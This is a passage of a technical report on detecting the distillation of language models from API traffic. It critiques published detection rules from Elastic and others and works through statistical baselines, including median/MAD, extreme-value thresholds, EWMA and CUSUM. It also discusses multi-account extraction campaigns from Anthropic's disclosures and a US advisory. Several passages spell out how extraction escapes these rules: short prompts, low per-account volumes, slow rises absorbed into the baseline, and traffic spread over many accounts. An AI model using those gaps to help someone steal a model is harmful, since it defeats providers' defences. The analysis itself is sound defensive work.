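Pooling also causes the rule to flag users whose work differs from the majority's. With 900 chat prompts of 1,000 tokens each and 100 agent prompts of 60,000 each, the threshold is about 24,600 tokens, and the rule flags every agent prompt. The rule might flag someone extracting a book in a conversation with a growing history, but it would flag coding agents for the same reason.

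### Fixed limits on prompts, calls and responses

Elastic's rule has no baseline. It runs every ten minutes, covers the previous 60, and selects users who meet three conditions:

- their longest prompt has more than 5,000 tokens
- they made more than 10 calls
- their responses average more than 500 tokens

It then calculates a risk score for each user who passes:

(longest prompt / 1,000) × number of calls × (mean response / 500)

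The last step keeps only scores above 10, but it removes nobody. A user who has met the first three conditions has a first term above 5, at least 11 calls and a last term above 1, so the score is always above 5 × 11 × 1 = 55. The filter would have an effect only if the company raised the limit past 55. The rule still uses the score to sort users.

The table applies the rule to an hour of traffic from several kinds of user. The coding agent's token counts are the averages that Zhu and colleagues measured, and it makes a call about every 28 seconds.

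| Traffic in one hour | Longest prompt | Calls | Mean response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distiller collecting long answers to short questions | 200 | 139 | 5,000 | Missed |
| The same distiller, with one extra 6,000-token prompt | 6,000 | 140 | 5,000 | Flagged, score 8,400 |
| Distiller collecting summaries of long documents | 10,000 | 139 | 600 | Flagged, score 1,668 |
| Harry Potter run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, if it took an hour | 118,000 | 480 | 245 | Missed |
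| Law firm summarising 12 contracts | 8,000 | 12 | 600 | Flagged, score 115 |
| Coding agent | At least 154,000 | 127 | 523 | Flagged, score at least 20,000 |

The prompt-length condition causes the rule's worst miss. The first distiller receives nearly 700,000 output tokens in the hour, but the rule does not flag the account because none of its prompts is long. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT, with a prompt of around 60 tokens, would not have met the condition either. The Harry Potter run had very long prompts, but its responses were too short to trigger the rule.

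One long prompt is enough to change the result, because the three conditions don't have to hold for the same request. Elastic describes the rule as finding users who "consistently generate high input token counts", but the query checks only the longest prompt of the hour. If the first distiller also pastes in one long document, the rule flags the account with a score of 8,400.

The coding agent gets the highest score, so an analyst working down the list would investigate it first. But if the log's prompt count leaves out cached text, the agent's longest recorded prompt could be much shorter and its score much lower. Its average response is just above 500 tokens, so an agent with slightly shorter responses would not be flagged.

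Each run covers an hour and runs start ten minutes apart, so a short burst of activity can match in six successive runs. Unless the company suppresses repeats, one busy lunchtime could produce six alerts.

The rule's labels suggest that Elastic regards it mainly as a check on cost and overload. The September 2026 version has MITRE's codes for denial of service and cost harvesting but none for extraction, although the description still mentions attempts to extract data. Elastic tags the rule "Noise: Low", which may be true for a company whose staff mostly chat with a model but seems unlikely for one that uses coding agents. Elastic lists authorised heavy use as the known source of false positives, and its investigation guide recommends checking whether the user has a business reason for it.

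### Other published rules

A newer rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026), counts calls rather than tokens. It targets membership inference by flagging an identity that makes at least 500 successful calls to one model within a short window. Elastic warns that a fixed threshold "only catches the loud variant" and that agents, chat applications and load tests will exceed any such threshold. The Harry Potter run's 480 requests would have fallen just short of 500 even if they had all occurred within one window.

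Elastic's *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* rule examines only audit records of someone listing a resource's access keys, although its name and thresholds suggest a test for distillation. It fires when a resource has at least 100 of these records or a response length of at least 1,000,000. A distiller could collect 50 million tokens of answers without creating any such record. The rule might help catch someone stealing keys, which can come before extraction, but Elastic labels it with MITRE's code for model extraction itself.

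Elastic's *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service*, which targets overload on the same service, requires at least 10 chat requests in a minute with an average request length of at least 5,000. It doesn't measure response length, so it also misses short prompts.

Cloud providers and other monitoring firms describe several alerts that compare traffic with past behaviour, but their descriptions are less precise:

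- Microsoft has a medium-severity alert called "Suspected wallet attack - volume anomaly". It covers high volumes of requests and responses that don't fit an AI resource's past use. The baseline belongs to the resource, so one user's extraction could disappear among the traffic of a busy application.
- Microsoft's *Alerts for Defender for APIs* includes an alert for web APIs in general. Its baseline is specific to one endpoint, the address that receives the requests, and to each status code, such as the code for success. That would separate a surge of successful calls from a surge of failed ones.
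- Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* has an activation period of 14 days, presumably to learn what is normal.
- Datadog's *Azure AI service high volume of chat requests*, still in beta, covers spikes in the number of requests.
- Rulehound's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Abnormal Token Usage* (2025) summarises a rule from the security company Panther that fires when total token use goes well above preset thresholds. It recommends checking for stolen credentials.

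Most of these rules concern cost. Microsoft explains that the prompts in a denial-of-wallet attack often look harmless, so a content filter misses them, but a change from the application's usual behaviour may still be visible. The same reasoning applies to distillation.

### Government guidance on token use

In October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its counterparts in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. According to gHale's *How to Manage SI Tokens* (2026), the guidance advises organisations to monitor their token use, set alerts for unusual activity and for approaching limits, and prepare for running out of tokens, whether through ordinary demand or an attack on their quota or budget.

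The guidance is for organisations that buy AI services and is mainly about keeping those services affordable and available. The Taiwanese news report *AI代理人引發安全擔憂 國際網路安全局發布Token消耗指南* (吳, 2026) describes three priority levels for AI capacity. Cyber defence and incident response come first, followed by core work such as compliance and policy analysis. Everyday tasks such as writing emails come last, and an organisation can restrict them when demand is high.

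Neither account gives a number of tokens at which an alert should fire, so each organisation has to choose its own. An alert for approaching limits could easily miss extraction. A company might have a limit of 5 million output tokens a day, normally use 1 million, and set the alert at 80% of the limit, or 4 million. A distiller with a stolen key could then take another 1.67 million a day, enough for 100,000 short answers in a month, without triggering it. Daily output would be 2.67 times its normal level, so the alert for unusual activity would have to catch the extraction.

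## Baselines that fit heavy-tailed and changing traffic

A useful baseline must handle occasional days that are far busier than usual and customers whose habits change. Statisticians have worked on both problems for decades, first in factories and later in computer networks, and most of the methods below come from that work. Tests on language-model traffic are rare, and the most relevant one examines prompt text rather than output volume.

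A hypothetical account illustrates the methods. It belongs to a small online shop whose help desk uses about 200,000 output tokens a day, including weekends. On day 9, the shop also generates descriptions of its 3,000 products, which adds 1.5 million tokens. On day 19, someone with a stolen key starts collecting answers, using 20,000 tokens that day and 20,000 more each day than the day before, reaching 240,000 on day 30.

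| Days | Output per day, in thousands of tokens |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 184, 229, 158, 207, 254 |
| 6–10 | 175, 200, 146, 1,700, 216 |
| 11–15 | 192, 281, 167, 239, 128 |
| 16–20 | 221, 183, 152, 225, 211 |
| 21–25 | 303, 268, 314, 279, 376 |
| 26–30 | 357, 358, 425, 369, 449 |

Each customer needs its own baseline because a few large customers can shift the average for a whole service. In one of Alibaba's workloads, Xiang and colleagues found that the average prompt got shorter between midnight and morning as one large client, whose prompts were shorter than average, sent more requests.

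### Separate days for learning and testing

The detector learns from days 1 to 15 and tests days 16 to 30, so a suspicious day can't raise its own threshold. Splunk's two-standard-deviation rule, by contrast, lets a suspicious response raise the threshold it is tested against.

A fair estimate of the false positive rate has to come from harmless traffic that was not used to set the threshold. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) took harmless prompts from public datasets, used 80% to build the baseline and choose the threshold, and kept 20% to measure false alarms. Their detector converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far a window of 1,500 prompts differs from normal traffic. It flagged 0.3% of harmless windows and every window made up entirely of extraction prompts. When extraction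 prompts were only 5% of a window, it flagged 59% of windows.

For a real account, the baseline should be built from earlier days and tested on later ones. If a company split the days at random, the baseline would include days later than some of the test days, and the test would not show how well the baseline handles change.

### Logarithms and the median

The usual threshold is the mean of the learning period plus some number of standard deviations. Without day 9, the shop's mean is 198,000 tokens and its standard deviation is 43,000. Including that day's one legitimate job raises the mean to 298,000 and the standard deviation to 390,000, nine times as large as before.

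Taking the logarithm of each day's total reduces the effect of very large values. It also turns percentage changes into equal steps, so a 30% rise is 0.262 in natural logarithms whether the account is large or small. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a guide for quality-control engineers, warn that treating lognormal data as normal will typically produce apparent outliers that are really ordinary values. (Adding one token to every total, as with ratios, allows for days with no output.)

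Logarithms alone don't solve the problem of the spike, which raises the standard deviation of the shop's logs from 0.22 to 0.60. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. If *y* is the logarithm of a day's output and *m* is the median of the learning period, then

MAD = median of |*y* − *m*|

score = 0.6745 × (*y* − *m*) / MAD

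The score uses the constant 0.6745 because half of all values in a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean. Dividing the MAD by 0.6745 therefore estimates the standard deviation, so the score can be read as a number of standard deviations. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest investigating values with scores beyond 3.5.

The shop's median is 200,000 tokens. On the log scale, the median of the 15 distances from that value is 0.178, which comes from the day with 239,000 tokens. Dividing by 0.6745 gives an estimated standard deviation of 0.264. The threshold is 3.5 of these standard deviations above the median, or about 504,000 tokens.

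| Threshold calculated from days 1–15 | Leaving out day 9 | Including day 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus 3.5 standard deviations, in tokens | 349,000 | 1.66 million |
| The same, in logarithms | 419,000 | 1.83 million |
| Median plus 3.5 × MAD / 0.6745, in logarithms | 445,000 | 504,000 |

Someone who took 833,000 tokens a day, enough for 50,000 short answers in a month, would bring the shop's daily total to about a million. That is below both thresholds based on the mean with day 9 included, but about twice the threshold based on the median.

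Using logarithms also reduces false alarms when there is no spike, as in the first row. If the logs of daily token counts on ordinary days follow a normal distribution, the shop would exceed the 349,000-token threshold set without logarithms about one day in 260, but the 419,000-token threshold set with them only about one day in 4,300.

The median and MAD provide this protection at some loss of precision. With only 15 normally distributed values, a standard deviation estimated from the MAD has a standard error of about 30%. If the estimate is 30% too low, a cut-off of 3.5 estimated standard deviations is only 2.45 true ones, and false alarms are about 30 times as common. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations of normal data, the cut-off that gave a 5% rate of false labels fell from 4.19 with 10 values to 3.60 with 40.

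Very quiet accounts need another safeguard. If more than half of an account's days have identical totals, the MAD is zero and the score is useless. Even when the MAD isn't zero, an account that goes from 200 tokens to 2,000 gets a high score for a trivial amount of text. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), which studies attacks that run up the cost of AI agents, uses both relative and absolute limits. Its middle setting flags a step if the prompt grows by over 10,000 tokens, or if it grows by more than three times the length of the first prompt and by at least 2,000 tokens. A similar minimum increase would work for daily output.

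### How much history a threshold needs

A company can also set a threshold directly from past values, without assuming a distribution. One such threshold is an empirical quantile, the value that a chosen share of past days exceeded. If the threshold is the highest value from *n* past days, and ordinary days are interchangeable, the next ordinary day has a 1 in (*n* + 1) chance of exceeding it.

The shop's highest output in 15 days was 1.7 million tokens, on the day of the catalogue job. Using that as the threshold would give a false alarm one day in 16 on average. Lowering the threshold to the second-highest day's 281,000 tokens would raise the rate to one day in eight.

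| Chosen false positive rate per day | Days needed if the highest past day is the threshold | Days needed for about 10 past values above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 200 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10,000 |

The last column is a better guide, because a threshold that depends on a single extreme day can be far too high or too low. Even with 10 values above the threshold, the actual rate of exceeding it could easily differ from the chosen rate by a third.

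Checking a false positive rate also takes a lot of history. Fifteen harmless test days without an alarm are consistent with a true rate as high as 18%. A company would need 299 such days in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

Extreme-value theory can be used to estimate rates too low to observe directly. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest values in a sample has one of a few shapes, whatever the rest of the data look like. The peaks-over-threshold method therefore fits a curve only to values above a high starting level.

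Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, adapted the method for continuous data. They generally use about 1,000 values to begin with and set the starting level, *t*, at the 98th percentile, which leaves about 20 peaks. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the peaks exceed *t*. This distribution has a scale, *s*, and a shape, *γ*, which is positive for heavy tails. For a false positive rate *q*, with *n* values and *N* peaks, the threshold is

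*t* + (*s*/*γ*) × ((*qn*/*N*)<sup>−*γ*</sup> − 1)

The shop would need nearly three years to collect 1,000 daily totals, but only six weeks to collect 1,000 hourly ones. Suppose the 98th percentile of its hourly output is 30,000 tokens, and the fit gives a scale of 6,000 and a shape of 0.2. For a false positive rate of one hour in 10,000, *qn*/*N* is 0.005 and the threshold is about 87,000 tokens. An empirical quantile would need almost 14 months of hourly data to reach the same rate.

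The smaller data requirement holds only if the shape estimate is accurate. With 20 peaks, an estimated shape of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.27, so the true value could easily be 0.4, which would raise the threshold to 140,000 tokens. The calculation also treats hours as independent, although busy hours tend to come together.

Measuring output by the hour instead of by the day can make steady extraction harder to detect. Someone collecting 100,000 short answers over a month through the shop's account would take about 70,000 tokens an hour. The account's total in a typical hour would be about 78,000 tokens, below even the lower hourly threshold, but its daily total of 1.87 million would be far above the daily threshold of 504,000.

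The tests of extreme-value thresholds come from other fields. Siffer and colleagues used their method to look for network scans, in which an attacker sends connection requests to many computers. They calibrated it on one day's internet traffic and tested it on the next day's. With *q* set at one in 10,000, it detected 86% of malicious traffic flows and wrongly flagged under 4% of harmless ones. The false-positive rate is much higher than *q* partly because *q* applies to 50-millisecond windows, and a flagged window can contain many harmless flows.

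*Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), a study of overload in mobile networks, recommends setting *q* between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which covers contaminated data streams in general, tested rates of one in 100 and one in 1,000. It describes rates below one in *n* as possible in principle but does not test them. Such rates are the main reason to use the method on a short history, so a company should count its actual false alarms before relying on the rate it chose.

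### Detecting a slow rise

Use of the stolen key never pushes the shop's daily total over its threshold of 504,000 tokens. The highest total after day 18 is 449,000. Each day is fairly ordinary on its own, but from day 21 onward every total is well above the median.

Two methods from factory quality control add up this kind of evidence. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, compare them in detail. The first is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959. If *x*(*t*) is the score for day *t*, the average is

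*Z*(*t*) = *λx*(*t*) + (1 − *λ*)*Z*(*t* − 1)

The average starts at zero, and *λ* sets how quickly the weight on earlier days shrinks. With *λ* at 0.133, today's score counts for 13.3% of the average, yesterday's for 11.5%, and so on. The alarm limit is *L*√(*λ*/(2 − *λ*)), where the multiplier *L* determines how often false alarms occur. With Lucas and Saccucci's value of 2.856 for *L*, the limit is 0.76.

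The second method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Each day, the sum changes by that day's score minus an allowance, *k*, and it resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. The allowance tends to pull the sum down on ordinary days, but the sum keeps growing after a sustained rise. JMP, which makes statistical software, sets *k* by default to half the increase the user wants to detect. For the shop, a 30% rise is almost exactly one standard deviation, so *k* is 0.5. Lucas and Saccucci's example raises an alarm when the sum passes 5.

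Suppose the shop's output rises by 30% and stays there without random variation, so that the daily score is 0.99. The CUSUM grows by 0.49 a day and passes its limit of 5 on day 11 of the rise. The EWMA approaches 0.99 in shrinking steps and also passes its limit on day 11.

Random variation can make the alarm come earlier or later, so statisticians use the average run length, which the statistical software maker SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. Lucas and Saccucci calculated these averages for normally distributed data. The table shows their shifts as percentages for the shop and includes their results for a simple daily limit of 3.09 standard deviations.

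| Lasting rise in the shop's output | EWMA | CUSUM | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (days between false alarms) | 465 | 465 | 500 |
| 14% | 33 | 38 | 201 |
| 30% | 10.1 | 10.4 | 54.6 |
| 70% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| 121% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The EWMA and CUSUM perform about equally well, and both detect small rises much faster than a daily limit does. The daily limit is slightly faster for the largest rise in the table. With the 3.5 cut-off used earlier, the daily limit would take about 160 days on average to flag a 30% rise.

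These detection times depend on how much an account normally varies. If the standard deviation of the shop's log volume were 0.53 instead of 0.264, a 30% rise would be only half a standard deviation, and the CUSUM would take about 38 days to detect it. Small rises in large accounts are also slow to detect. If the account in the earlier distillation example had a standard deviation of 0.264, the CUSUM would need about four weeks to detect its 17% rise, by which time a 30-day collection would be nearly finished.

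The stolen key's output grows every day, so it is detectable sooner than a steady rise of 30% might suggest.

| Day | Output, in thousands | Score | EWMA (limit 0.76) | CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 21 | 303 | 1.57 | 0.19 | 1.07 |
| 22 | 268 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 1.68 |
| 23 | 314 | 1.71 | 0.50 | 2.89 |
| 24 | 279 | 1.26 | 0.60 | 3.65 |
| 25 | 376 | 2.39 | 0.84 | 5.54 |

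Both methods raise an alarm on day 25, the seventh day of the theft. By then the thief has taken 560,000 tokens, enough for about 1,100 short answers. If nobody noticed, the total would reach 1.56 million by the end of day 30.

The false alarm figures in the table cover both rises and falls. A detector that flags only rises would have about 930 days between false alarms for each account, so a provider with 10,000 similar accounts would get about 11 a day. An inaccurate baseline makes false alarms much more frequent. In the shop's case, a median based on 15 days has a standard error of about 9%. If the median were 9% too low, ordinary days would look slightly busy, and false alarms would come roughly every 100 days.

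A single spike can also set off a CUSUM. If the shop had run its catalogue job during the test period, the score of 8.1 would have pushed the sum over the limit in one day. Lucas and Saccucci examine a rule that leaves out a single value more than four standard deviations from the target and raises an alarm if two occur in a row. For the shop, four standard deviations above the median is about 575,000 tokens. Lucas and Saccucci don't recommend the rule for routine use, because outliers should be investigated. Keeping the daily threshold as a separate check deals with that objection, since an analyst would still see the catalogue job.

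### New accounts

A new account has no history, so its first baseline has to come from a peer group of accounts with similar uses. If a company groups accounts by output volume, a distiller's peers will be other heavy users and its volume will look normal. Grouping by application type and model avoids this, but it depends on customers describing their applications honestly.

*Anomaly Detection in Streaming Nonstationary Temporal Data*, by Talagala, Hyndman and colleagues, applies a related approach to large collections of data streams. They use extreme-value theory to set a boundary for the collection's typical behaviour, then look for unusual streams within a sliding window. The paper describes a general statistical method and provides no evidence about language-model accounts.

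As an account builds up history, its own record should gradually replace the group's. Partial pooling does this with a weighted average:

baseline = *w* × (account's average) + (1 − *w*) × (group's average)

All the averages are in logarithms. If values are normally distributed and days are independent, the best weight after *n* days is

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *σ*²/*τ*²)

where *σ* is the standard deviation from day to day within an account and *τ* is the standard deviation between accounts in the group. A group whose members are very similar gets more weight, as does any group when the new account's output is erratic.

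Suppose *σ* is 0.6 and *τ* is 0.3, so *σ*²/*τ*² is 4. The group typically receives 200,000 tokens a day, while the new account averages 800,000. After four days, *w* is 4/8, or one half. The natural logarithms of the two daily volumes are 12.21 and 13.59. Their average, 12.90, converts back to a baseline of 400,000 tokens a day.

| Days of history | Weight on the account's own record | Baseline, in tokens |
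|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 317,000 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 400,000 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 566,000 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 696,000 |

The threshold for a new account has to be high, because there is too little history to tell whether a busy account is usually busier than its group or was busy only that day. On the first day, the relevant standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.3²), or 0.67. A cut-off score of 3.5 then corresponds to about 2.1 million tokens, so a distiller who opens an account and takes 1.67 million tokens a day scores 3.2 and is not flagged.

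Averaging over two days reduces the day-to-day variation but not the differences between accounts. The standard deviation falls to 0.52, and the same distiller scores 4.1. A company should keep comparing an account's average with its peers' averages even after the account has its own baseline, since 1.67 million tokens a day will soon look normal against that baseline. The online marketplace from the earlier example also receives 1.67 million tokens a day, so it would get the same score if it were in this group.

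Information about a task can sometimes predict token use better than an account's history. *TokenCast* (2026) predicts how many tokens an agent will use on a task. On questions about long documents, its average error at the start of a task was 32,200 tokens with GPT-5.4, compared with 44,000 for a forecast that used the median of past tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the errors were 28,700 and 40,500. These were benchmark tasks, not customer traffic, but the reduction in error of about 27–29% suggests that a detector with information about the agent's task would classify some unusual totals as ordinary.

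### Weekly cycles and new models

Traffic from many accounts follows the working week. Nixon and colleagues found daily and weekly cycles throughout a year of traffic on the Chutes service, even as total demand rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and fell into early 2026.

An office might use 250,000 tokens on each working day and 50,000 on each weekend day. Its median over the whole week is 250,000, so a Sunday with 250,000 tokens has a score of zero, even though that is five times the usual Sunday usage. Comparing Sundays only with other Sundays would reveal the change, but four weeks of data would give only four values. Splitting the record into working days and weekend days is a reasonable compromise, giving 20 working-day values and 8 weekend values over the same period.

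Changes to models are harder to plan for because customers don't always know about them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. It identified 37 likely changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks, a model-hosting company.

If a change to the model made the shop's answers 30% longer, the CUSUM would probably raise an alarm within two weeks, even though nobody at the shop had changed what they were doing.

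A provider can check whether other accounts on the same model changed at the same time. If the median account's volume rose by 25% and the shop's by 30%, only a 4% rise remains unexplained (1.30/1.25 = 1.04). The provider can then raise the shop's baseline by 25% and keep the rest of its history. This works less well for models with few customers. On Chutes, the number of models in use on a given day grew from fewer than 100 to over 400 at its peak, so some models probably had few customers.

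When a company has to restart the calculation, it can start the EWMA or CUSUM halfway to its limit instead of at zero. Lucas and Saccucci found that this reduced the CUSUM's average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4. The average time between false alarms fell only from 465 days to 430.

### When the baseline has learned the extraction

Updating a baseline every day keeps it current, but also lets a slow theft raise it. Siffer and colleagues handle changing data by subtracting a moving average of recent normal values. If the shop did this with the previous seven days, the average would lag about four days behind. The stolen key's output grows by 20,000 tokens each day, so the gap would stay at about 80,000 tokens for as long as that growth continued. On day 30, the thief would be taking 240,000 tokens, but the shop's output would appear to be only 80,000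 above normal.

A company can prevent this by updating the baseline more slowly and comparing it with an older version. If this month's median is double last quarter's, the company should find out why, even if no single day triggered an alert.

Unusual peaks can also leave a threshold too high for a long time. When Siffer and colleagues tested their method on magnetic field measurements, the upper threshold stayed high after the upward peaks stopped, because the method stored every earlier peak. They suggest storing only the most recent ones.

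Extraction that began before the learning period is the hardest to detect. Suppose the thief had been taking a steady 60,000 tokens a day from the shop since before day 1. The median would be 260,000 instead of 200,000, and the account would look stable. A CUSUM that also tested for decreases would probably raise an alarm about a week after the theft stopped.

A median baseline can't correct for extraction that covers most of the days in its window, because the median then reflects the extraction traffic. By Iglewicz and Hoaglin's formula, the median of 15 days can withstand arbitrary changes to up to seven of them.

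Liu, Guo and Dong mixed extraction prompts into the supposedly harmless ones to measure how a contaminated baseline affected their prompt-text detector. All the windows in the last two columns contained some extraction.

| Extraction prompts in the baseline | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% extraction flagged | Windows with 10% extraction flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
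| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0% |

The detector flags any difference from its baseline. When extraction made up 5% of the baseline traffic, the detector treated windows with the same proportion of extraction as normal and flagged harmless windows as anomalous. A detector that flags only rises in volume would also miss the extraction, but it would raise far fewer false alarms because harmless traffic would fall below the baseline.

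Liu, Guo and Dong recommend starting the baseline with traffic known to be harmless and controlling what enters it later. For an account that may have been compromised from the start, the customer's other records can provide that starting point. For example, if a shop's help-desk software shows 1,000 replies a day averaging 200 tokens each, those replies account for 200,000 of the day's 260,000 tokens, and the shop can investigate the other 60,000.

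## Extraction spread over many accounts, and the evidence added to volume

A baseline for one account helps little when an extractor has thousands of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 per account over the whole of the campaigns, while the small shop in the product-description example sends 3,000 requests in a month.

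### Volume per account in Anthropic's disclosures

Accounts varied around the February average. Moonshot made over 3.4 million of the exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 each. That leaves an average of about 570 for the accounts that DeepSeek and MiniMax used. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns, so outsiders cannot convert these totals into daily rates.

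Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives enough detail to calculate daily rates for four of them. It doesn't give token counts for the campaigns, so the last two columns of the table use assumed answer lengths of 500 and 5,000 tokens.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day | Daily output per account, short answers | Daily output per account, long answers |
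|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 | 430,000 | 4.3 million |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 282 | 141,000 | 1.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 | 6,700 | 67,000 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 5.6 | 2,800 | 28,000 |

The earlier example of a new account in a peer group gives a rough test for the campaigns in the table. Accounts in that group typically received 200,000 output tokens a day, and the detector flagged a new account on its first day only above about 2.1 million. Only Alibaba's accounts would exceed that threshold, and only if their answers were long, which is plausible because Anthropic says Alibaba's program made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. A Xiaomi or Moonshot account would receive less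 output than a typical account in the group, whether its answers were short or long.

Even Alibaba's rate isn't extraordinary for an API account. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues recorded called the model about once every 28 seconds, so one developer's agent would make 860 calls in under seven hours.

These are averages, and some accounts probably stood out more than others. If a tenth of Alibaba's accounts sent half the traffic on the busiest day, they averaged about 4,300 exchanges each. Zhipu also rotated through its accounts, so fewer than 273 may have been active at any one time. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in the same ten days but doesn't say how many accounts sent them.

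The combined volumes are very large. Anthropic counts over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, about 1.6 million a day. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported a much smaller figure from an earlier accusation. Moonshot made over 23 million exchanges in the same May to July period, and DeepSeek made over 12.1 million in 14 days in July.

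Anthropic made all of these attributions itself. In February, it based them on IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the accounts and, in some cases, what other companies had seen on their own services. For example, metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is better evidence than traffic volume, but Anthropic has published its conclusions without the logs. It also competes with the companies it names and has long supported US controls on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how people interpret the figures.

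### The joint advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the companies spread their requests across the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, resellers and pools of shared subscriptions, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

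The advisory officially supports Anthropic's account but isn't fully independent of it. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies cite industry disclosures of networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. They also repeat Anthropic's February finding that MiniMax moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. SecureWorld adds that the agencies offer no direct evidence of government involvement.

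The agencies' dates are wrong or very loose in at least one passage. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither had been released by then.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry's Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese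 AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

These replies defend distillation in general but, as reported, don't address the allegation that the companies used fake accounts to get around a ban on access from China.

The agencies advise AI companies to monitor three things related to volume. The first is how much a subscription is used compared with its intended use. Suppose subscribers to a consumer plan typically receive 50,000 output tokens a day, and one subscription receives 900,000 every day. That is 18 times the usual amount for the plan, though it would be modest for an API customer who pays by the token. A team sharing the subscription or a very keen user could explain the difference.

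The second sign is a new account that goes straight to its maximum use. People trying a service often start with a few requests, while a program can use its full allowance within minutes. But a company running a benchmark before choosing which model to buy can do the same. Fifty accounts that all open in the same week and go straight to the limit would be much harder to explain innocently than one.

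The third is throughput on the scale of a large business, which CyberInsider describes as coming from consumer subscriptions. CyberInsider says the agencies also recommend looking for automated use around the clock and for one account used from several IP addresses.

All three could flag a heavily used account, but they would probably miss a Moonshot account that sends fewer than six requests a day. They can also flag honest customers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe thousands to millions of queries on one topic as far beyond legitimate use, yet the online marketplace in the earlier example sends 100,000 requests about products in a month. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) concludes that volume alone can't establish malicious activity, because large business workloads produce some of the same signals.

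### Adding up weak evidence

Linking accounts can reveal extraction that is undetectable in any one of them. Suppose a provider gives every account a daily score that averages 0 for harmless traffic and has a standard deviation of 1. A score of 0.3 is then 0.3 standard errors above the harmless average, where the standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation. Harmless accounts score above 0.3 on about 38% of days.

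If *n* accounts have scores *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, the combined score is

*Z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₙ) / √*n*

The scores of independent accounts partly cancel out, so the sum of *n* scores has a standard deviation of √*n*. Dividing the sum by √*n* gives a combined score with a standard deviation of 1. If extraction raises every score by 0.3, the sum rises by 0.3*n* and the combined score by 0.3√*n*. For 400 accounts, that is 0.3 × 20, or 6. A harmless group would score that high about one time in a billion.

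The table shows how the combined score grows with the number of accounts, using the same cut-off of 3.5 as for single accounts.

| Accounts correctly linked | Average combined score | Chance of exceeding 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.07% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 3.0 | 31% |
| 136 | 3.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 6.0 | 99.4% |

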